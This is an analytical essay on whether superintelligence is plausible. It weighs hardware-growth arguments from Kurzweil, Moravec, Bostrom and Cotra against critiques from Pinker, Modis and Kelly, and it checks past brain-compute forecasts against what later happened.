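# Hype, exponential hardware growth and the plausibility of superintelligence

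## Superintelligence and the argument from growing computing power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms human minds "in virtually all domains of interest". Many people came to expect such an intellect because computers kept getting faster. For decades the power of a chip doubled about every two years, and it was natural to suppose that machines would eventually match the human brain and then surpass it. Critics reply that fast calculation is not intelligence, that exponential trends end, and that people mistake their excitement about the latest systems for evidence about future ones.

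In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from Good's definition and adds that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's machine is better than humans at *every* intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than its human makers could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's definition allows exceptions because it requires superiority only in "virtually all" areas. A system that outclassed people at nearly everything but was mediocre at AI research would meet his definition without setting off an intelligence explosion.

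Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest idea than superintelligence. It means an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary a good deal. Chalmers doesn't use the term and applies "AI" to any system at least as intelligent as an average human. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Building a model takes training compute once, and each use of the model takes inference compute.

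The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a much larger claim in *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005). By transcendence he means that people will leave behind the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with machines far more intelligent than they are. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his views, reports that he expects an AI that can do everything a human being can do by 2029, and a merger that multiplies human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. Kurzweil calls the later event the Singularity. He borrowed the word from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Futurists use the word more loosely for a point of radical change brought about by superintelligence. Superintelligence would not necessarily lead to transcendence, because a machine could be more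 intelligent than every living physicist without making people any less mortal.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that superintelligence is coming may mean any of the following:

- It is possible: nothing in physics or logic rules it out.
- It is likely at some time.
- It is near, a matter of decades or less.
- It will come in a runaway burst, with each generation of machines quickly building a better one.

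Evidence that superintelligence is possible is often no evidence that it is near. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) asks the reader to imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein had in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the brain's work is computation, simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron would produce such an AI in principle, even if doing so is hopeless in practice. If thousands of sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen were added, most people would call the result superintelligent. Aaronson says that one could accept all of this and still think that nobody will build such a thing for millennia, and that AI research so far has covered 0.00001 per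 cent of the distance, or none.

Chalmers's estimates show that someone can think human-level AI is likely without thinking it is near. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Good had expected his machine by 2000. That error is a reason to doubt Good's sense of timing, but it barely weakens his reasoning about what such a machine could do.

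The runaway burst is a separate claim. IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by an engineering magazine, describes it as a series of cycles in which machines go from one generation to the next in weeks or days instead of years. Kurzweil gives firm dates but expects steadier progress. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that the two views conflict, because Kurzweil extends a smooth curve through the arrival of self-improving machines, where Good expected the curve to bend sharply upwards. A burst might come in the twenty-third century, and a superintelligence might arrive in fifteen years through gradual improvement. Refuting the burst therefore does not refute the claim that superintelligence is near, though showing that superintelligence is impossible would refute every other claim on the list.

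### The hardware argument

The argument from hardware is mainly an argument that superintelligence is near. *Singularity review repost* (2012) describes Kurzweil's core claim as being that progress in microelectronics and software will give us computers that equal and then far exceed human reasoning. It names Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months, as the key to all of it.

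*Excerpts from The Spike* illustrates the inference. If machines a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the 1990s could mimic a human mind, human-level AI would arrive somewhere between 2005 and 2030. If the brain instead does its processing inside individual cells, which would give it a million times as much power, the date moves back by about thirty years, because a factor of a million is about twenty doublings at eighteen months each. Much of the argument's appeal is that, under exponential growth, even a very large underestimate of the brain's power delays the predicted date by only a generation.

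What the calculation yields, though, is a date for hardware. Getting from there to superintelligence takes more, and written out in full the reasoning has four premises:

1. Compute for AI will keep growing exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage per year and so with a constant doubling time.
2. More compute, with better software, yields more capability.
3. That capability is general and, if it continues to grow, passes the human level in virtually all domains.
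4. Growth then continues, fast and far beyond the human level.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that superintelligence will arrive at some date. That date depends on the growth rate and on an additional figure, the compute needed for human-level performance, which is why this literature devotes so many pages to estimating the brain's computing power. Premise 4 adds the burst, and the argument for transcendence also needs it. Premise 3 assumes that superintelligence is possible, and none of the premises supports that assumption.

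The argument depends on the words "with better software" in premise 2. Without them it would be implausible, since nobody thinks that a pocket calculator would become a physicist if it ran fast enough. Kurzweil granted that computing capacity alone will not produce AI, and he looked to the study of the brain for the missing software. The premises must also all be true. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together only about a 40% chance.

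### Pinker and the pixie dust

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known reply in IEEE Spectrum in 2008: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." He also complained that people treat being able to imagine a future as evidence that it will happen. His examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars, which people imagined when he was a child but which never arrived.

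Taken literally, the pixie-dust remark misrepresents Kurzweil's position, because premise 2 also requires better software. Pinker made a stronger case in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson. He argued that intelligence is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and that it makes no sense until someone specifies the goal and the environment. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. On this view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and engineering progress gives us "better and better gadgets" rather than a general superintelligence. This objection challenges premise 3 by disputing that more compute produces general intelligence, and it would hold even if compute grew forever.

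Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence and offers the example of a sped-up Einstein instead. Pinker replied that Einstein's politics were naive, and that a machine that produced naive politics in seconds would hardly count as superintelligent. This objection seems fair against a single sped-up Einstein. It is less convincing against thousands of sped-up experts in every field who can talk to one another, because Bostrom's definition requires only that the system greatly exceed human performance, and human performance in politics is not very good.

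Pinker made two further points about speed. The first is that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster barely helps. (If each added element doubles the number of candidate theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets the searcher cover theories with about ten more elements.) Aaronson replied, rightly it seems, that the machine in his thought experiment already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts in that search before it was sped up. Pinker's second point is harder to answer. Scientists who think a thousand times faster would still have to wait for results from particle accelerators, wet labs and clinical trials. Aaronson concedes this about his own example. The wait limits how fast a superintelligence could pull ahead, which is a problem for premise 4, but it doesn't affect whether superintelligence is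 possible.

### The charge of hype

Another objection is that people believe the conclusion because of hype, meaning promotional claims that are stronger than the evidence offered for them. On this view, hype about present computers takes the place of an argument about future ones. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, calls the story of the singularity sweeping, simple and wrong. The story follows exponential growth to its logical conclusion and arrives at the singularity. He thinks the sheer boldness of the idea "pushes aside incredulity". Pinker said much the same of language models in 2022. He thought people said the models were approaching AGI because they were "gobsmacked" by what the models could do, and that nobody had analysed what AGI would consist of.

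The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* lists slogans ranging from "AI is impossible" in 1972 to "we know how to build AGI" in 2025, and asks how much of the discussion is about AI and how much is about an imagined technology. The same entry says that the field has a long history of overestimating its impact, but that most predictions of the last five years were underestimates, so discounting every forecast is not a reliable way to correct for hype. Pinker, for example, remarked in his essay that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer email or draft a legal brief except to show how well it could fake one. His remark was a poor guide to what such models would soon do for people, though his point about the meaning of "general" does not depend on it.

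If the charge of hype is correct, it explains why many people hold a belief on poor grounds, but better grounds may still exist.

### What follows when an argument fails

Refuting the hardware argument removes the support it gave to superintelligence, so someone who believed in superintelligence only because of that argument should now believe in it a good deal less. Similarly, if a man predicts rain because his knee aches, and a doctor shows that aching knees have nothing to do with the weather, he should go back to whatever he would have believed without the knee, not start expecting sunshine. To show that superintelligence is impossible, or even improbable, a critic needs a separate argument, for instance that minds cannot be mechanical or that human beings are already near the limit of possible intelligence.

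In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 based on hardware trends. He has since marked the article obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, no longer endorses the date or the argument. He continued to expect superintelligence, but for different reasons.

In 2008 Pinker wrote, "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". This claim goes beyond refuting the argument from growing computing power, and it is justified only if he can also answer every other argument for a singularity.

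### Chalmers's argument from extendible methods

Chalmers published the most careful of them two years later. He argues for superintelligence in three steps: there will be AI of at least average human level; if there is AI, there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++, his label for superintelligence. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

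He gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave as a human does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. Simulating a brain would take a powerful computer, but with centuries available to develop one, it hardly matters whether chips double in power every two years or every twenty.

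Chalmers calls a method of making intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Given this definition, the step to AI+ depends entirely on the claim that AI will come from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to it. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation is doubtful too, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a rougher one. Direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution do seem extendible, since people have found ways to improve almost every program yet written.

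Chalmers relies on Good's reasoning for the last step. That reasoning assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis.

Several familiar objections miss Chalmers's argument. The end of Moore's law affects only its timescale, because the only important role of fast hardware in the argument is to support his claim that the later steps will come quickly. The pixie-dust objection does not apply because he stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. He even agrees with the critics about forecasting, saying that software is the biggest bottleneck and that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide". His argument also did not depend on excitement about current systems, since he thought in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding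 the right algorithms.

Most philosophical objections to machine minds also do not refute Chalmers's argument. John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave just as we do and still understand nothing. Chalmers can accept this and keep his conclusion, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that human thought can do things no computation can. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer, and that if brains exploit exotic physics, engineers could exploit it too. Evidence that the brain is not a mechanism at all would undermine his argument. He thinks it unlikely that the brain is not a mechanism, but does not regard the question as settled.

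Other objections are stronger, including Pinker's doubt about general intelligence. Chalmers takes it seriously and restates the argument without the term. His version needs only some capacity that can increase itself, perhaps programming ability, and a correlation between that capacity and the abilities people care about. Whether a machine that gets better at writing programs also gets better at physics or diplomacy is then an empirical question. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question, though he suspects that there are enough of them.

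Diminishing returns are the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis. If one generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers finds this less plausible than proportional growth because small differences in design ability among humans already make large differences to what they design. His comparison of Alan Turing with an average person is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about machines several generations on.

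Chalmers thinks the defeaters most likely to prevent a singularity are motivational. People, or the machines themselves, may not want to build the next generation of machines, or may act to prevent it. In a critical reply, Prinz says he thinks the most serious problem is that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity.

Chalmers's argument depends on hardware more than it first appears to. Machine learning, which produced GPT-3 and its successors, is one of his extendible methods. He imagines researchers extending it by improving the learning algorithm and prolonging the learning process. But a longer learning process takes more compute, and if prolonging it is the main way to make such systems more capable, a limit on compute also limits how far the method can be extended. Chalmers allows for something like this, observing that most feedback loops in nature peter out for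 lack of resources such as energy. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, but gives no figures.

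## Moore's law, exponential curves and the computing power of the brain

Moore's law is the main evidence for premise 1, that compute will keep growing exponentially. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The popular figure of eighteen months comes from David House, an Intel executive. The choice greatly affects forecasts. Over twenty years, a quantity grows by a factor of about a million if it doubles every year, about 10,000 if it doubles every eighteen months, and about 1,000 if it doubles every two years.

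Moore's law describes what one industry has achieved, and no law of physics requires it. It also covers only the number of transistors, while the more relevant measure for AI is how much computation a given sum of money buys.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate is itself growing.

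The trend began long before the chip, and Kurzweil traces it through five technologies, which he calls paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Each technology improves slowly at first, then fast, and then levels off as engineers reach its limits, which gives an S-curve. In a reply to critics on the website Edge, Kurzweil says that innovation turns these S-curves into one continuing exponential, because a new technology takes over when the old one stalls. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to come next.

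Randy Isaac of IBM thought that Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil thinks that there is a deeper cause, and he gives a small mathematical model of it. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Together these give dW/dt = kW, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W, and the solution is a double exponential. (The formula that Kurzweil prints is a little different. It has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to the faster curve.)

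This model depends on the second assumption, that twice as much computing produces knowledge twice as fast. That may not hold if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. For example, if knowledge W grows at a rate proportional to the square root of W instead of W, it grows only as the square of time rather than exponentially. Chipmakers have needed many more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement, which is evidence against the assumption.

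The historical evidence is also weaker than the 49 data points make it seem. The claim that a new technology always takes over rests on four changes of technology. These give some reason to expect a fifth, but a chart of famous computers omits the technologies that people hoped would take over and never did.

### Telling an exponential from a logistic curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that all natural growth follows S-curves. The simplest of these is the logistic curve, which describes, for example, rabbits in a fenced field. The rate of growth is proportional both to the number of rabbits already there and to the room left for more. With few rabbits, the second factor hardly changes and the population grows exponentially. As the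 field fills up, growth slows towards zero. If M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness, the population at time t is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

Exponential and logistic growth are hard to tell apart. For example, one quantity might start at 1 and double every year forever. Another might start at 1 and grow at nearly the same rate at first, but follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

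| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, a logistic curve with a ceiling of a thousand is 3 per cent below the exponential, a gap smaller than the error in most measurements of technology. With a ceiling of a million, the logistic value is 32.0, which matches the exponential to three significant figures. Someone with five years of data therefore cannot tell whether growth will stop at a thousand, at a million or never. Ten years later, the values on the two logistic curves differ by a factor of more than thirty.

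Modis calculates when a logistic curve becomes visibly different from an exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is above it by p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 15 per cent, which he thinks most people would accept as clear. The ceiling is then about seven times the current level.

This is a good argument against confidence in exponentials, but it gives Modis only a lower limit on future growth. If the data still fit an exponential well, the ceiling is probably at least seven times higher than the present level, and it could be seven million times higher. To get an upper limit, he adds a second claim, that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has covered roughly a tenth of the distance to its ceiling. He compares a process below that point to a tree seedling, which a rabbit can still eat.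 By his fit, US oil production was at 7 per cent of its ceiling when cars had replaced horses, and the world's population was at 8 per cent when the population explosion began. He concludes that a trend already changing society can grow by a factor of 14 at most.

Computing is a counterexample, because the number of transistors on a processor grew a thousandfold after the effect on society had become obvious. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1993, when Intel's Pentium processor had about 3.1 million transistors. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which Modis mentions as the latest evidence for his S-curve, had about 3.1 billion.

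Modis's forecasts have a mixed record. An S-curve he fitted to data up to 1988 predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of US deaths, when others feared far worse, and later data agreed with it. For Moore's law, he expected less than an eightfold increase after 2012, with the ceiling reached by the late 2020s. An eightfold increase on Poulson would be about 25 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max chip had 92 billion in 2023, which implies a doubling time of a little over two years since Poulson. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33 per cent of the population, at least for a time, but it is now about twice that. Modis acknowledges that such fits can be very uncertain. In another case, where the data covered less than a quarter of the curve, he puts the error on the ceiling at up to 75 per cent either way.

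Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection with his series of technologies. He agrees that Moore's law is an S-curve but denies that computing as a whole will level off this century. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve, which levels off too. His examples are the discovery of the chemical elements, which came in four bursts over three centuries, and the Italian railways, which came in three waves. Kurzweil doesn't really dispute this, and thinks that the limits of matter and energy will constrain growth within a couple of centuries. Modis thinks that growth will stop much sooner, mostly because people will no longer want more computing power, just as they stopped wanting faster cars. Both men therefore accept that there is a limit but disagree about where it is. The example above shows that curve-fitting cannot settle this disagreement, so settling it requires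 information about energy, materials, money and demand.

### The missing knee

Exponential curves have no "knee", although Kurzweil has often said that growth turns explosive at one. In a discussion printed by Partisan Review (2000), a speaker who appears to be Kurzweil describes exponential growth as flat and unnoticeable until it reaches "that explosive knee". The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) explains that an exponential has the same shape at every scale, so the apparent knee depends on where the graph ends. On a graph that ends at year 20, a quantity that doubles every year seems to take off around year 16. If the graph runs to year 40, the same curve looks flat at year 16 and seems to take off around year 36. The apparent knee is always near the right-hand edge, so people always think they have just passed it.

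The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same objection at a Singularity Summit at Stanford, where Kurzweil also spoke. The position of the knee depends on the units even if it is defined, as some people suggest, as the point where the slope equals one. A curve measured in thousands of transistors would have its knee ten doublings later than the same curve measured in single transistors. According to the blog post *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, Hofstadter doubted the short timescales and the "hockey-sticks", but worried that mainstream scientists were not taking the core ideas seriously. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records that he later gave up his long-held view that AI was "infinitely far away". He changed his mind because of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, which does not affect the mathematical objection.

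The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the objection further in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on his site The Technium. He discusses a chart in Kurzweil's book that shows major events in the history of life and technology arriving faster and faster. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal axis shows time before the present. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years short of the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity seemed to be happening already. Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

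Suppose, as a simplified case, that major events occurred 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. On Kurzweil's axes they form a straight line. Continuing the line puts further events 1 year ago, then a tenth of a year ago, then a hundredth, with infinitely many before today. They pile up at whatever date the author has called "the present". Memory makes this worse, since people recall more events from the recent past and rate them as more important. Modis, who collected the data for one of Kurzweil's central charts of this kind, admits this bias. A friend told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. The exponential Modis fitted to his milestones put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and implied an infinite amount of change by about 2023.

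Kurzweil replied within months in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). He agrees that forecasters should not extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and says the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated. He thinks they may extend a straight line if the time axis is linear, but only after checking that new technologies are available to continue the trend. He also agrees that an exponential curve looks the same at every point. He uses "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing, rather than a point of infinite growth.

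Kurzweil's best point is that the same proportional growth can have much larger consequences later on. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic plot but changed the world. This seems right, and it partly justifies talk of a "knee" in the curve. But the curve's shape can't show that the present is special, so Kurzweil needs some other reason to think that a particular level matters. He was not always careful about this. In 2001 he wrote that computing had just entered the second half of the chessboard, after the fable in which grains of rice double on each square. A few years later, in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he said that we were entering the explosive part of the curve "right now". Sam Altman,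 the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while describing progress as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. If Kelly is right, people living through exponential growth would say this kind of thing at any date.

### The brain as a threshold

Most forecasters support their predictions with an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which sets the level that exponential hardware growth has to reach.

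The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such estimates in the 1970s. He first counted the brain's switching operations and compared them with those in computer circuits. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that this gave about 10^12 operations per second, which his colleagues thought horribly pessimistic. AI researchers' computers then performed about a million per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised the estimate to 10^13 and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010.

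His later method starts from the retina, the part of the nervous system that he thought scientists understood best. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives the steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in the image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions per second.
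4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

Step 4 assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Nobody knows whether that is true. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used the resulting figure to predict that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. He also argued that AI tends to improve at the pace that researchers' hardware does. That would help explain why AI had disappointed people, since researchers' computers had stayed at a million instructions per second for two decades. He expected minds to appear later than the hardware, and wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

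Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach this level by 2010 and that a $1,000 machine would do so between 2020 and 2023. By 2006 he was giving a range of 10^14 to 10^16, based on programs that reproduced what particular brain regions do.

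In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the low estimate of the brain's computing power, and about 10^17 as the high estimate, for a simulation that includes every neuron. He cautioned that the low estimate depends on replacing brain tissue with efficient code, which programmers can do only after learning what the tissue does. For most of the brain, that knowledge might not come until someone had already built a human-level AI. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach 10^17 in about 2015 if speed doubled every year, or 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months. He concluded that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century. In a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he assumed a doubling time of two years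 and still expected computers to reach the high estimate before 2019, but he found the time needed to solve the software problem harder to analyse.

The most thorough estimate is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compared several methods. One counts what neurons and synapses do, and another, like Moravec's, scales up from computer programs that match a part of the brain. A third uses physics to set a limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. His estimates based on neurons and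 synapses mostly fell between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He offered no date for AI, and said that creating the software might be very hard.

All of these figures are for running a mind. None of them tells a forecaster how much calculation it takes to produce one.

### From brain estimates to a distribution of dates

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wanted a date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a different target from superintelligence, though a superintelligence would presumably hit it. She first asked how much training compute a transformative system would need if researchers had to build it with the methods of 2020, and she took six possible answers from biology:

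- The lifetime anchor is the calculation that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about thirty years, this is 10^24 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is all the calculation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, roughly 10^41 FLOP.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much calculation per second as a brain, and then use trends in machine learning to work out how much training a model of that size needs. They differ in how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well: seconds to minutes, hours to days, or weeks to years.

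Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined probability of 65 per cent, evolution and the genome 10 per cent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all these estimates of compute were too low. The resulting probability distribution over the compute required spans more than fifteen powers of ten.

She then estimated when someone could afford each amount of compute, given that compute gets cheaper, better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and developers spend more. Suppose, using round numbers close to hers, that a system needs 10^34 FLOP and a billion dollars buys 10^26. The gap is a factor of 10^8, or about 27 doublings. If the price of compute and the amount required each halve every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two years, the three trends together provide 1.3 doublings a year. The gap closes in about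 twenty years, or somewhat later if spending reaches a limit first. A requirement a thousand times larger adds only about eight years. Repeating the calculation for every amount in the distribution gives a distribution of dates. Cotra's median was about 2050.

In 2022 she moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 to about 35 per cent. She now set a lower bar, a system that could automate AI research itself, and thought that training with quick feedback was more likely to be enough. Deep learning had also kept improving as models grew. The median moved ten years in two years while her estimate of the brain's computing power stayed the same, which suggests that the forecast depended less on biology than the report's name implies.

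Yudkowsky had already attacked this approach in a 2021 essay, which called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AIs use computing power so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. In his view, the compute needed for machine intelligence depends on what its designers know, and might range from more than evolution used, with poor methods, to less than a brain uses in childhood, with very good ones. He cited Moravec's 1988 forecast as an earlier example of the same trick. He nevertheless suspected that AI would arrive before 2050.

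Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If evolution produced intelligence by blind search, engineers with as much computing power as evolution used should be able to do the same. Cotra's estimate of that computing power is incomplete, because it counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Someone repeating the process would also have to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved.

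Yudkowsky seems right that no anchor determines the computing requirement. But Cotra largely acknowledges this by using a distribution that spans more than fifteen powers of ten, and anyone who doesn't know the requirement still has to spread the probability somehow. The report does show that steady growth takes developers through a very wide range of possible requirements within a few decades. Its median is much less well supported, since it depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgement.

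### The record so far

Enough time has passed to check the hardware forecasts. The table uses the measured speed of the fastest supercomputers and the speed of consumer graphics cards, which are the cheapest common source of fast calculation.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | supercomputer by 2010 | 2002 |
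| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | cheap machine in the 2020s | a $2,000 graphics card, 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | supercomputer by 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 machine, 2020 to 2023 | missed |

Bostrom's success was probably not luck. Supercomputer speed doubled sixteen times between the end of 1997 and 2018, an average of once every fifteen months, which is in the middle of the range of doubling times he used. Part of the growth came from governments buying bigger machines, but he had forecast the speed of the best machine, whatever it cost.

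Kurzweil was wrong about the $1,000 machine, and his error counts against double exponential growth in particular. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century implies about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card released in 2025, does about 10^14 at ordinary precision. It does about 3 × 10^15 with the crudest arithmetic that AI programs can tolerate and Nvidia's most generous way of counting. The second figure may be fairer, because Kurzweil had simple neural network calculations in mind, but it is still below his curve by a factor of more than fifty per dollar. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Growth had continued, but it had slowed down instead of speeding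 up. Nanotube circuits did not take over either, and engineers got much of the improvement from silicon chips that do many simple calculations at once.

These results test premise 1 but provide little evidence about whether brain-level hardware leads to brain-level intelligence, which was the reason for estimating the brain's computing power. Supercomputers passed Moravec's first figure in 2002, his second in about 2005 and Kurzweil's in 2013, and no human-level AI followed at the time. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil had said that it would follow at once. But if the software may arrive at any time after the hardware, reaching the hardware level without AI can't refute the forecast, and the later arrival of AI does little to confirm it.

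The timing of the AI boom seems to support Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. AI systems began to do a good deal of expert work in that decade, though people still disagree about whether any of them amounts to AGI. His estimate of the brain's computing power was also at least a reasonable guess at what was needed to run a capable system. A language model with 100 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses at each step) needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a word or part of a word. At a hundred of these per second, faster than anyone talks, it uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little below his estimate for the brain.

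Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread over three months, that is more than 10^18 FLOP/s, over ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the brain. The total is also twenty times Cotra's lifetime anchor, yet GPT-4 was not transformative in her sense. She had given that anchor only 5 per cent of the weight, so this does little to undermine her report, but it shows that the most natural biological comparison was too low for the methods people used.

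The estimates also covered so wide a range that a boom at almost any time in the early twenty-first century would have fallen close to somebody's date. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 is about thirteen doublings. Supercomputers took sixteen years to cross it, and cheap machines take longer. A forecaster who knew nothing about brains and always said "in about thirty years" would have produced dates similar to Cotra's in 2020 or Bostrom's in 1998.

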